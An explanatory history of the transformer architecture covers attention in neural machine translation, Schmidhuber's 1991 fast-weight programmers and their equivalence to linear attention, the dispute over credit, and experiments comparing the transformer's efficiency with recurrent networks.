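# The origins of the transformer and the dispute over how new it was

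## From attention in translation to the transformer, 2014 to 2017

The transformer is a neural network design for processing sequences such as text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models now use it. The design turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), then updates all the vectors several times, mixing into each one some information from the others. It mixes them using attention, a weighted average in which better-matching vectors get more weight.

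The dispute is over how new the transformer was. Researchers had used attention in translation since 2014, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who co-invented the main network the transformer displaced, says his own work from 1991 included a simpler relative of the whole design. Arguments about this tend to confuse three questions: who published an idea first, whether the later authors got it from the earlier ones, and how much better the new design performed. Answering one doesn't settle the others, because a person can publish an idea decades early and influence nobody, and a design made of familiar parts can still perform far better than everything before it.

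### Recurrent networks and the single vector

Before 2017 the usual tool for text was the recurrent neural network (RNN). It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, the hidden state. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the plain version, which in slightly simplified notation is

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

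Here xₜ is the vector for the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, W and U are tables of learned weights, and σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. Training passes an error signal backwards through the steps and uses it to adjust the weights. Each step back multiplies the signal by another factor, so over a long sentence it tends to shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. The network then has trouble learning that the third word matters for the fortieth.

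Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997, eases the problem with a separate memory vector c that changes by addition. In the form that later became standard, the update is

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ ĉₜ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ĉₜ is the candidate new content. The gates fₜ and iₜ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and the previous state. They set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. (The 1997 version had no fₜ and kept all the old memory; Schmidhuber and two colleagues added that gate around 2000.) When fₜ is close to 1, old content passes forward almost unchanged, and so does the error signal on its way back.

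Translation adds a difficulty, because the input and output differ in length and word order. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, dealt with it by training two recurrent networks together. The encoder turns the source text into one fixed-length vector, and the decoder produces the output from that vector. Sutskever and his co-authors did the same with four-layer LSTMs. Their system stored every sentence in 8,000 numbers, regardless of its length.

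They also found that feeding in the source sentence backwards raised their BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation, but they believed that the reversal helped by putting the first source words close to the first words of the translation. If so, the distance between corresponding words had been lowering the score considerably.

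### Attention in 2014

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the single vector was the bottleneck, and they got rid of it. Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. Joining their states at position j gives a vector hⱼ that describes the sentence with an emphasis on the words around j. The system keeps all of these vectors. To produce the i-th word of the translation, it then goes through three steps:

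1. It scores every source position against the decoder's current state sᵢ₋₁, using a small neural network: eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ).
2. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. It takes the weighted average of the source vectors: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.

The decoder receives the average cᵢ along with the previous output word. Because every step is differentiable, ordinary training adjusts the scoring network together with the rest of the model, and nobody has to label which French word corresponds to which English one.

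Later work describes the same operation in terms of queries, keys and values. The query is the vector to match, the keys are the vectors it is matched against, and the values are the vectors that go into the average. In a small example, the query is (1,0), the keys are (1,0) and (0,1), and the values are 10 and 20. Each key's score is its dot product with the query, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The scores are 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73 for the first position and 0.27 for the second, so the output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 ≈ 12.7. In the 2014 system, the decoder state was the query, and the source vectors were both the keys and the values.

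The authors trained systems with and without attention on the same English-French data, for about the same time, and compared them with Moses, a conventional translation system built on a table of phrases. The "50" in the names below is the maximum sentence length in training.

| System | BLEU, all test sentences | BLEU, sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| RNNencdec-50 (no attention) | 17.82 | 26.71 |
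| RNNsearch-50 (attention) | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| RNNsearch-50, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

On all sentences, the attention model scored almost five points below Moses, the phrase-based system. Comparing 36.15 with 33.30 makes the attention model look almost three points better, but those scores come from different columns. The neural systems' vocabularies held only the 30,000 most frequent words of each language, so the right-hand column leaves out the sentences where they were weakest. Moses also had an extra 418 million words of text to learn from.

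The gain over the system without attention, nearly nine points on all sentences, is much harder to explain away. Attention may not account for all of it, because the attention system also had a second encoder that read the sentence backward. But the results by sentence length fit the diagnosis. Without attention, quality fell steeply as sentences got longer, while RNNsearch-50 held steady even at fifty words and beyond. In one long test sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", the system without attention mistranslated the phrase, making the right depend on his state of health.

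Good neural translation was still possible without attention. Sutskever and his co-authors scored 34.81 on the same test set without it, by combining five LSTMs and using a larger vocabulary. One of their networks alone scored 30.59, still above the best attention result on all sentences.

Bahdanau and colleagues name a precedent for the idea in Alex Graves's 2013 work on generating handwriting, in which a network computed weights over the characters of a text while drawing them. Those weights could only move forward along the text, which suits handwriting, but translation often has to reorder words.

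### Attention spreads, 2015 to 2017

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, simplified the scoring. One of their options was the plain dot product used in the worked example, with no scoring network. On English to German, it reached 18.6 BLEU when attention covered the whole source sentence, against 17.3 for a version with a learned matrix between the two vectors. The version with the matrix scored higher when they limited attention to a window of about twenty source words around a predicted position. In their abstract, they report a gain of 5.0 BLEU points over systems without attention, though 1.3 of those points came from feeding earlier attention results back into the decoder's input.

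*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) described a system closer to the transformer's design. The network stores each item as two vectors, one for matching and one for output, which correspond to the transformer's keys and values. It takes the dot product of a query vector u with every matching vector, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and computes the weighted sum o of the output vectors. It then repeats the lookup with u + o as the new query. Each lookup is called a "hop". Learned vectors added to the stored items mark their positions.

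When applied to predicting the next word of a text, the network looked back over as many as 200 stored words in up to seven hops. It was still recurrent in a sense, but over hops rather than words. On Text8, an extract from Wikipedia, perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next word; lower is better) fell from 187 with two hops to 147 with seven, compared with 154 for a tuned LSTM. On the smaller Penn Treebank, the network's best score was 111 and the LSTM's was 115. The margins are modest, but they show that a network could match an LSTM without reading the words in order. It still lacked a way for the stored words to exchange information. Only the query changed from hop to hop, so the vector for "bank" was the same whether the text was about rivers or money.

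Attention among the words of a single text, now usually called self-attention, provides that exchange. Cheng, Dong and Lapata built it into an LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016). They replaced the single memory vector with a list that gains one slot per word. At each new word, the network scores all the earlier slots and uses their weighted average in place of the previous state used by an ordinary LSTM. With one layer, this lowered perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 115 to 108. However, the scores for each word depend on the average computed at the previous word, so the network still has to process the text in order.

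Five months later, a group at Google dropped the recurrent network altogether for the narrower task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The system in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) passes each word through a small feed-forward network (a plain network with no memory), then matches every word of one sentence with every word of the other by dot product. It runs a second feed-forward network on each word together with its weighted match, and adds up the results. It can process all the words at the same time. This basic version had 382,000 parameters (learned weights) and classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly. The best system from Cheng and colleagues had the same accuracy with 3.4 million parameters. Adding an optional first step, self-attention within each sentence,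 raised the accuracy of the Google system to 86.8%.

That is a small gain on a simple task, in which the system picks one of three labels and never generates text. The system also made little use of word order. Given a sentence about horses pulling a carriage that held people and a dog, both versions accepted that the horses were riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. Still, this is probably the most telling of the earlier papers on the question of influence, because one of its four authors was Jakob Uszkoreit, whom a footnote in the transformer paper credits with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention.

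In *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017) computed several sets of attention weights over the same sentence in parallel, so that each could pick out a different aspect of it. They added a penalty in training to keep the sets from duplicating one another. The method partly resembles the transformer's multiple "heads", but the attention sits on top of an LSTM, and the queries are vectors learned in training that stay the same for every sentence, rather than being computed from its words.

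In May 2017, a month before the transformer, a team at Facebook also showed that translation did not need recurrence. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) used convolutions, which compute each position's vector from a small window of neighbours. Stacking layers widens the range of words covered, so six layers with windows of five words cover 25 words. Every decoder layer had its own dot-product attention to the source sentence. The model added position vectors to its input and processed all positions of a sentence in parallel during training. It beat Google's LSTM translator by 0.5 BLEU on English to German and translated about ten times faster. Within a sentence, however, information still passed between words only through the convolution windows.

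### What the transformer does

Vaswani and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder but used self-attention in place of everything that had carried information along the sequence. *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design (Uszkoreit, 2017), uses the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can connect them, while self-attention compares the two directly in a single step.

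Each word's vector yields a query, a key and a value through three learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. Apart from the division by √dₖ this is ordinary dot-product attention, as the authors themselves point out. The division is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. In the worked example, a query of (5,0) in place of (1,0) gives weights of 0.993 and 0.007, and the output is practically the first value. In that regime small changes to the scores hardly move the weights, so training gets very little signal. Scaling the original example by √2 gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and an output of 13.3, a slightly flatter mix.

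The model runs eight of these operations in parallel in each layer. Each "head" has its own matrices and works on vectors of length 64 instead of the full 512, so eight heads take about as much computation as one full-sized head. In an English-to-German translation test, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads also did slightly worse than eight.

After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. It expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets negative values to zero, and projects the result back down to 512. Residual connections and layer normalisation make a deep stack of these layers trainable. Residual connections add each step's input to its output, so a layer only has to learn a correction. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to keep its numbers in a steady range. The encoder and decoder have six layers each. Each decoder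 layer has an extra attention step over the encoder's output, which serves the same purpose as attention did in 2014.

Self-attention by itself ignores word order. If the input words are shuffled, it produces the same vectors in the shuffled order. "Attention Is All You Need" therefore adds a position encoding, built from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, to each input vector. Learned position vectors, as in the Facebook system, gave nearly identical results.

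During training, the correct translation is already available, so the decoder can work on all its positions at once. A mask sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and stops the model from copying the answer. Working in parallel suits graphics processors, which are fast at large matrix multiplications but slow at long chains of small steps. When the trained model translates new text, the decoder still produces one word at a time.

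Self-attention compares every word with every other. For n words and vectors of length d, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With d = 512, self-attention needs roughly a tenth of the recurrent layer's operations for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text. Self-attention was therefore well suited to translating single sentences. For longer inputs, "Attention Is All You Need" mentions restricting attention to a neighbourhood of each word.

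### Which parts were new

Gundersen writes in *A History of Large Language Models* that "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced an architecture that was in some sense "all attention", although attention already existed. The transformer took its residual connections from Kaiming He and colleagues' work on image recognition, and its layer normalisation from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Lei Ba, Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton.

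| Part | Published precursor | New in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted average | Bahdanau and colleagues | Nothing |
| Dot-product scores | Luong and colleagues; Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Division by √dₖ |
| Separate keys and values | Sukhbaatar and colleagues; Gehring and colleagues | Separate matrices for each head |
| Attention within one sequence | Cheng and colleagues; Parikh and colleagues | Its use in every layer, as the main carrier of context |
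| Several weightings in parallel | Lin and colleagues, with fixed queries | Heads whose queries come from the words |
| Feed-forward step at each position | Parikh and colleagues | Repetition in every layer |
| Position information in the input | Sukhbaatar and colleagues; Gehring and colleagues | Sine and cosine encoding |
| Residual connections, normalisation | He and colleagues; Ba and colleagues | Nothing |
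| Sequence-to-sequence model without recurrence over words or convolution | None that the authors knew of | The whole design |

The last row is the paper's own carefully worded claim to novelty. The authors call the transformer, to the best of their knowledge, the first "transduction" model to rely entirely on self-attention without convolution or "sequence-aligned" recurrence. Transduction means turning one sequence into another, so the claim leaves out the sentence classifier of 2016. "Sequence-aligned" leaves out the memory networks, whose recurrence ran over hops.

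"Attention Is All You Need" credits its immediate predecessors fairly openly. It cites every attention paper in the table and four earlier uses of self-attention, including those by Cheng and colleagues, Parikh and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues. The credit is less specific in places. Luong's paper appears in a general list of work on recurrent models. When the paper names the two common kinds of attention, it cites the 2014 translation paper for the additive kind, which scores with a small network, but cites nobody for the dot-product kind. It cites Graves's 2013 paper for generating sequences one element at a time. The reference list includes Schmidhuber's 1997 LSTM paper and a 2001 chapter on why recurrent networks struggle with long-range dependencies, but none of his work from 1991.

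## Schmidhuber's 1991 claim and the mathematics behind it

Schmidhuber's claim concerns *Learning to control fast-weight memories*, a six-leaf technical report he wrote at the Technical University of Munich, dated 26 March 1991. A journal version with the same title followed in 1992. In *Deep Learning* (2019, updated 2026), a history of his group's early work, Schmidhuber calls the system the first transformer variant and names it the "unnormalized linear Transformer". He adds that his 1993 paper on a recurrent extension, *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables*, already described learning "internal spotlights of attention".

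The mathematical part of this claim is correct and takes only a few lines of algebra to check. It's much harder to say what this implies about credit.

### One network that programs another

An ordinary network's weights stay fixed once training ends, so it has to store any information about the current input in its hidden state. Schmidhuber wanted to use the weights themselves as short-term memory, because a network has far more weights than units. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others, for example, has 10,000 weights. Schmidhuber credits Christoph von der Malsburg with introducing fast-changing weights in 1981. He claims to have been the first to have one network learn, by gradient descent (the usual method of reducing error step by step), how to change the weights of another.

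A companion conference paper, Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), describes the system in detail. At each time step, a slow network receives the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which receives the same input and produces the answer. The slow network's weights change only through training. Neither network has recurrent connections, so only the fast weights carry information from one step to the next.

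In the simplest version the slow network has one output for every fast weight, which for the layer above would mean 10,000 outputs. The alternative needs only 200. The slow network puts out a FROM pattern, with one number for each input unit of the fast network, and a TO pattern, with one number for each output unit. The change to the weight from unit a to unit b is the product of the two matching numbers:

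Δwₐᵦ = sₐ sᵦ

Multiplying every FROM number by every TO number gives a table of changes, called the outer product of the two patterns.

Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, ran two experiments. In the first, the fast network had three inputs, for events A, B and C, and one output, so it had three fast weights. It had to switch its output on whenever B occurred for the first time since the last A, however long the gap between them. The system learned this within 300 time steps when the slow network had one output for each fast weight, but needed up to 800 when it used the FROM and TO patterns.

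The second experiment simulated a driver who parks in one of three slots and later has to find the car. The slow network briefly received the slot number, along with three inputs that flickered at random. Later the fast network received a signal labelled "WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?" and had to identify the slot. The fast network again had three weights, and the system learned the task within 6,000 steps. Schmidhuber reports this result only for the version with one output per weight, so the conference paper's evidence for the outer-product rule comes from a single task with three weights.

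These were toy problems, but they showed that gradient descent could teach a network to use another network's weights as memory. In both experiments, the program squashed each fast weight into the range from 0 to 1 after every change. The equivalence with attention holds for the version that adds up the changes without this step. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace that version to the 1992 journal paper.

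### The same sum in a different order

In today's terms the FROM pattern is a key k, the TO pattern is a value v, and the input to the fast network is a query q. (In 1991 the query was simply the raw input. Current versions compute it with a learned matrix, as the transformer does.) Let W be the table of fast weights, empty at the start. Writing and reading are then

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜ qₜ

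After t steps the table is the sum of everything written so far, Wₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ. Putting that into the second line gives

yₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) qₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ)

The expression on the right is attention without the softmax. It takes the dot product of the query with every stored key, then sums the values using those scores as weights.

The two sides always give the same answer but need different amounts of storage. On the right, the system keeps every key and value and compares the query with every key, so both the storage and the work per word grow with the text. On the left, it adds each key-value pair to the table and then discards the pair. With keys and values of 64 numbers each, the table holds 4,096 numbers however long the text is, while the stored keys and values reach 1.28 million numbers after 10,000 words. With the table, the total work of reading a text grows in proportion to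 its length, hence the word "linear".

The cost of the saving shows up in the earlier example, which had the value 10 under the key (1,0) and the value 20 under (0,1). With single numbers as values, the table is just a row:

W = 10 × (1,0) + 20 × (0,1) = (10, 20)

The query (1,0) now returns exactly 10, where softmax attention gave 12.7. The result is exact because the two keys are perpendicular, so the query has no overlap with the second one. Storing a third value, 30, under the key (0.6, 0.8) changes the table to (28, 44), and the same query then returns 28. The new key overlaps with the first key by 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the answer. Querying with the new key also gives the wrong value, 52 instead of 30.

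The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 for training simple networks, reduces this interference. Before writing, the system looks up what the table already returns for the new key, and it writes only the difference:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + β (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The number β sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the table (10, 20) returns 22 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so the error is 30 − 22 = 8. At full strength, β = 1, the system adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8), and the table becomes (14.8, 26.4). The new key now returns exactly 30. The query (1, 0) returns 14.8, which is much closer to 10 than 28 is.

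On these three items, softmax attention does worse than the delta rule, returning 18.4 for the query (1,0). But a network with softmax can learn to use longer queries, which put more weight on the best match. For the query (10,0), the scores are 10, 0 and 6, nearly all the weight goes to the first item, and the output is 10.4. With the purely additive table, the longer query only multiplies the answer by ten, to 280. Dividing by the sum of the scores, as some linear transformers do, gives 17.5 for either query. Irie and Gershman likewise describe softmax as a retrieval function that can separate one item from many. They point out that without it, a store that grows forever has no more power than a table of fixed size.

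### How researchers found the link

The connection between fast weights and attention was in print before the transformer. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added a table of fast weights to a recurrent network:

A(t) = λ A(t−1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

Here h is the hidden state, λ makes old entries fade and η sets how strongly the network writes new ones. The hidden state serves as key, value and query. The authors used the rearrangement shown above and concluded that the fast weights were "exactly equivalent to attending to past hidden vectors", with weights given by dot products and by how long ago each vector occurred.

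They tested the network on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct answer is 9, the digit that followed c. With 20 hidden units, it got 1.8% of the answers wrong, while an LSTM got 60.8% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the benefit of the design was that it gave a small network extra memory.

This paper is also the best lead on whether Schmidhuber's work influenced the transformer, because Ba and colleagues knew that work. They credit his 1993 paper with pointing out that backpropagation could train a system of this kind from end to end, but add that he had not implemented the use they had in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Ba's co-authors, was then working partly at Google Brain. However, Vaswani and colleagues cite the layer normalisation paper that he and Ba co-wrote, not the one on fast weights. The transformer also stores copies of all its past activity, which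 Ba and colleagues wanted fast weights to avoid.

Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced the name "linear transformer" in 2020. They replaced the softmax with a simpler function φ, applied separately to keys and queries, so that the score of a key is φ(k) · φ(q) divided by the sum of all such scores. Applying φ separately allows the sum to be reordered. A second running total, of the keys alone, gives the divisor. Schmidhuber calls the additive system of the early 1990s "unnormalized" because it omits this division. Irie and Gershman note that later work has found the division unnecessary in practice. They also point to an older form of the same algebra in a 1964 result by Mark Aizerman and colleagues, which showed that a simple learning machine can either keep a table of weights or compare each new input with its stored examples.

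A year later, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber spelled out the equivalence with the work of the early 1990s in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) and used it to find a weakness in linear transformers. If each key is made of d numbers, at most d keys can all be perpendicular to one another. With 64 numbers per key, a purely additive table can therefore hold at most 64 items without leaking between them, and a text of ordinary length has many more words than that.

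Their remedy was the delta rule, with the slow network setting the strength β for each word. They tested it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using models of about 40 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Perplexity on the test text was 34.1 for an ordinary transformer, 38.3 for a linear transformer with the additive rule and 35.2 with the delta rule. The delta rule therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the linear and ordinary transformers.

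### Fast weights in current language models

In that system, now known as DeltaNet, each correction depends on the table left by the previous one. This seemed to force the computer to work through a text in order during training, a practical drawback, until Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to train it in parallel in 2024. They then added gradual forgetting in Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the old table by a number between 0 and 1 before correcting it, so the network can clear out material it no longer needs. Irie and Gershman show that several other recent designs, including RetNet and Mamba2, fit the same scheme and differ mainly in how the table fades. They report that Gated DeltaNet beats DeltaNet at language modelling, though not yet reliably at other tasks.

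Some large language models now use these designs, usually alongside ordinary softmax attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and softmax attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses the same ratio with a refined version of the rule, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2026) again combines Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention. Keeping some softmax layers makes sense, because a fixed table blurs its contents. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their designs, so it is unknown how far those models use fast weights.

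### What the equivalence leaves out

Writing outer products into a table is algebraically equivalent to attention without softmax. This equivalence covers one operation inside one layer. The softmax, multiple heads, deep stack and training recipe do not follow from it.

According to Irie and Gershman, researchers who build fast-weight models today typically take a transformer, replace the self-attention and keep the rest, including the heads, the feed-forward blocks and the residual connections. A language model built on DeltaNet therefore combines a memory rule descended from the 1991 work with an architecture that is largely the 2017 design. Irie and Gershman also say that the plain linear transformer performs far below the softmax version, which weakens any argument that the missing softmax is a minor detail.

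The name is also open to objection. Schmidhuber began calling the 1991 system a linear transformer only after others had coined "transformer" and then "linear transformer". In his conference paper, he presented the method as a way of binding values to variables and as an alternative to recurrent networks. The later name doesn't affect the mathematics, but to readers who haven't seen the derivation, "the first Transformer variant" suggests much more than two small networks and an update rule.

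### The argument over credit

Even if two formulas are identical, that doesn't show that the later authors learned theirs from the earlier one. Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 paper on attention in translation cites a handwriting network by Alex Graves, who had been Schmidhuber's student. But that network did not rewrite another network's weights, as the 1991 method did, so the citation connects the paper to someone from Schmidhuber's laboratory but not to the 1991 method.

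Schmidhuber argues that credit doesn't depend on influence. Whoever publishes a method first should get credit for inventing it, and whoever later makes it popular should get credit only for that. He therefore holds that the 2014 attention paper should have cited him, whether or not Bahdanau and his coauthors had read his work.

Schmidhuber attributes the missing quadratic attention to the price of computing, which was about a million times higher in 1991 than in 2022. He says that no journal would then have accepted a network whose computation grew with the square of the input length. This is a plausible reason for choosing the linear form, but it doesn't show that the linear form would have worked as well, and the later experiments found that it works less well.

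Crediting the first publication also means considering work from before 1991. Karl Steinbuch in the 1960s and Teuvo Kohonen in 1972 described associative memories, which store pairs of patterns in a table of weights and use one pattern to recall the other. Kohonen's version writes with an outer product and reads by multiplying the table with a query, exactly as in the equations above. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber do not give this work priority, because the earlier systems used fixed rules to store patterns that someone supplied, whereas the slow network of 1991 learned which keys and values to produce.

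That difference is real, and it is probably the strongest part of Schmidhuber's case. But it depends on what surrounds the formula, and a defender of the 2017 paper can argue that if learned keys and values make the 1991 system a new invention despite Kohonen's formula, then softmax attention in a deep stack of heads and feed-forward layers has a similar claim to be new despite the 1991 formula.

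In *Five Months in Munich* (2026), the computer scientist Andreas Maier takes a position between the two sides. He was responding to an essay that Schmidhuber published that June, with a preface in which David Ha of Sakana AI wrote that "virtually every core building block" of modern systems appeared within a few months of 1991. Maier accepts that the mechanism of unnormalised linear attention existed in the early 1990s, and he wants later papers to cite it. He credits Vaswani and colleagues with the particular combination of scaled attention, multiple heads, position information, normalisation, training recipe and hardware-friendly matrix shapes that made attention work on real text. This seems a fair division of the credit for publishing each part first. But Maier gives no evidence that any of the eight Google authors had drawn on the 1991 report, so his essay adds little on the question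 of influence.

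## Experiments on how much the transformer improved

In experiments comparing the transformer with earlier designs, estimates of how much computation it saved range from none to a factor of several hundred. The estimates differ mostly because researchers compared different models at different sizes.

### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model and a big model, whose vectors were twice as long. On eight graphics processors (GPUs), the base model took 12 hours to train and the big one took three and a half days. They compared both with GNMT, Google's LSTM translator; ConvS2S, Facebook's convolutional network; and an LSTM system that used a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each word through only a few of many sub-networks. Some of the other systems were ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. The amount of computation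 is given in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

| System | BLEU, English–German | Training FLOPs | BLEU, English–French | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
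| Transformer (base) | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (big) | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

How much computation the transformer saved depends on which models are compared. On English to German, the base transformer beat the GNMT ensemble with about a fifty-fifth of the computation ((1.8 × 10²⁰) ÷ (3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 55), but ensembles use a lot of extra computation to gain a point or two of BLEU. ConvS2S, a single network, used about 2.9 times as much computation as the base transformer (9.6 ÷ 3.3). On English to French, the base transformer scored below every rival, and the big transformer used about a fifth of the computation of the best single-model rival.

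Most of these ratios don't account for the transformer's higher score. One can try to correct for this by estimating how much computation a rival would have needed to match it. The ConvS2S ensemble used eight times the computation of the single network and scored 0.83 points higher on English to French. At that rate, ConvS2S would need about 190 times the big transformer's computation to reach the transformer's score of 41.8. The same calculation for Deep-Att, an older LSTM system that scored 39.2 alone and 40.4 as an ensemble, gives almost 400 times.

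I would not lean on either number, and neither should anyone else.

 

"Attention Is All You Need" gives the English-to-French score as 41.8 in its table but 41.0 in its text, and using 41.0 lowers the estimated speed-up from 190 times to about 25. On English to German, the big transformer and the single GNMT network took the same amount of computation to train, so comparing computation alone would show no speed-up, even though the transformer scored 3.8 points higher.

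The FLOP counts are rough. "Attention Is All You Need" multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed. Time a GPU spends waiting therefore counts as computation, which matters most for recurrent networks.

### A recurrent network with the transformer's techniques

New architectures usually arrive with new training techniques, and comparing finished systems can't separate their effects. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, tried to separate them by applying the newer techniques to a recurrent translation model. They worked at Google, and two of them, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, were among the transformer's eight designers.

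They built a system called RNMT+ based on GNMT. It had six LSTM layers in the encoder, each reading in both directions, eight in the decoder, and no self-attention. They took layer normalisation and multi-head attention from the transformer, putting the normalisation inside each LSTM cell and using the multiple heads for the decoder's attention to the source sentence. They also adopted two training techniques common to recent systems. Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each correct word. Synchronous training makes all the GPUs finish a step before the weights change, and it worked only when the learning rate started low and rose gradually.

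The GPU-hours below multiply the training times by the number of GPUs, which was 32 for RNMT+ and ConvS2S and 16 for the transformers.

| System | BLEU, English–French | GPU-hours | BLEU, English–German | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | – | 24.67 | – |
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 14,016 | 25.01 | 640 |
| Transformer (base) | 39.43 | 1,440 | 27.26 | 272 |
| Transformer (big) | 40.73 | 1,920 | 27.94 | 768 |
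| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 3,840 | 28.49 | 1,280 |

RNMT+, the recurrent network, beat the big transformer on both language pairs. Its 0.27-point lead on French is small, given that the transformer's score varied by about 0.19 points between successive checks late in training. But GNMT had trailed the big transformer by 1.8 points on French and 3.3 on German, and RNMT+ closed the whole gap without self-attention. Borrowed techniques account for only part of that improvement, because RNMT+ also had a stronger encoder than GNMT.

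RNMT+ took more GPU-hours to train than the big transformer, however, twice as many on French and 1.7 times as many on German, because it used the hardware less efficiently. For a pair of 50-word sentences, a forward pass took 28.1 billion operations in RNMT+ and 31.2 billion in the big transformer. But each GPU processed only 30 examples a second with RNMT+, against 50 with the transformer, so it performed little more than half as many operations per second. Estimating FLOPs from training time, as Vaswani and colleagues did, would have made the transformer appear to need less computation than RNMT+.

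Chen and colleagues then removed the techniques one at a time on English-to-French translation. Without multiple heads, RNMT+ lost 0.6 points and the transformer lost 0.9. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 points and the transformer lost 0.2. Neither system trained stably without layer normalisation. Without synchronous training, RNMT+ lost 1.3 points and the transformer became unstable.

They also swapped halves of the two systems. A transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. From this they concluded that self-attention was better at representing the source sentence and recurrence better at producing the translation. Yet most large language models descend from the transformer's decoder. Their best French system put transformer layers on top of a trained RNMT+ encoder and scored 41.67, higher than either design alone.

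### How the gap changes with computation

The translation experiments compared each design at only one or two sizes. To measure how the gap between designs changes as models grow, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. If an LSTM needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a transformer needs C/f, the gain is f, which may change as C grows.

Whether it does depends on the scaling exponent. For language models, the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) tends to follow a curve of the form

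L = E + A C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest shrinks. With α = 0.067, ten times the computation removes about 14% of the reducible loss, and with α = 0.093 it removes about 19%. Setting the losses of an old and a new method equal gives

f(C) = k C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant. If the exponents match, the gain is the same at every budget. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing.

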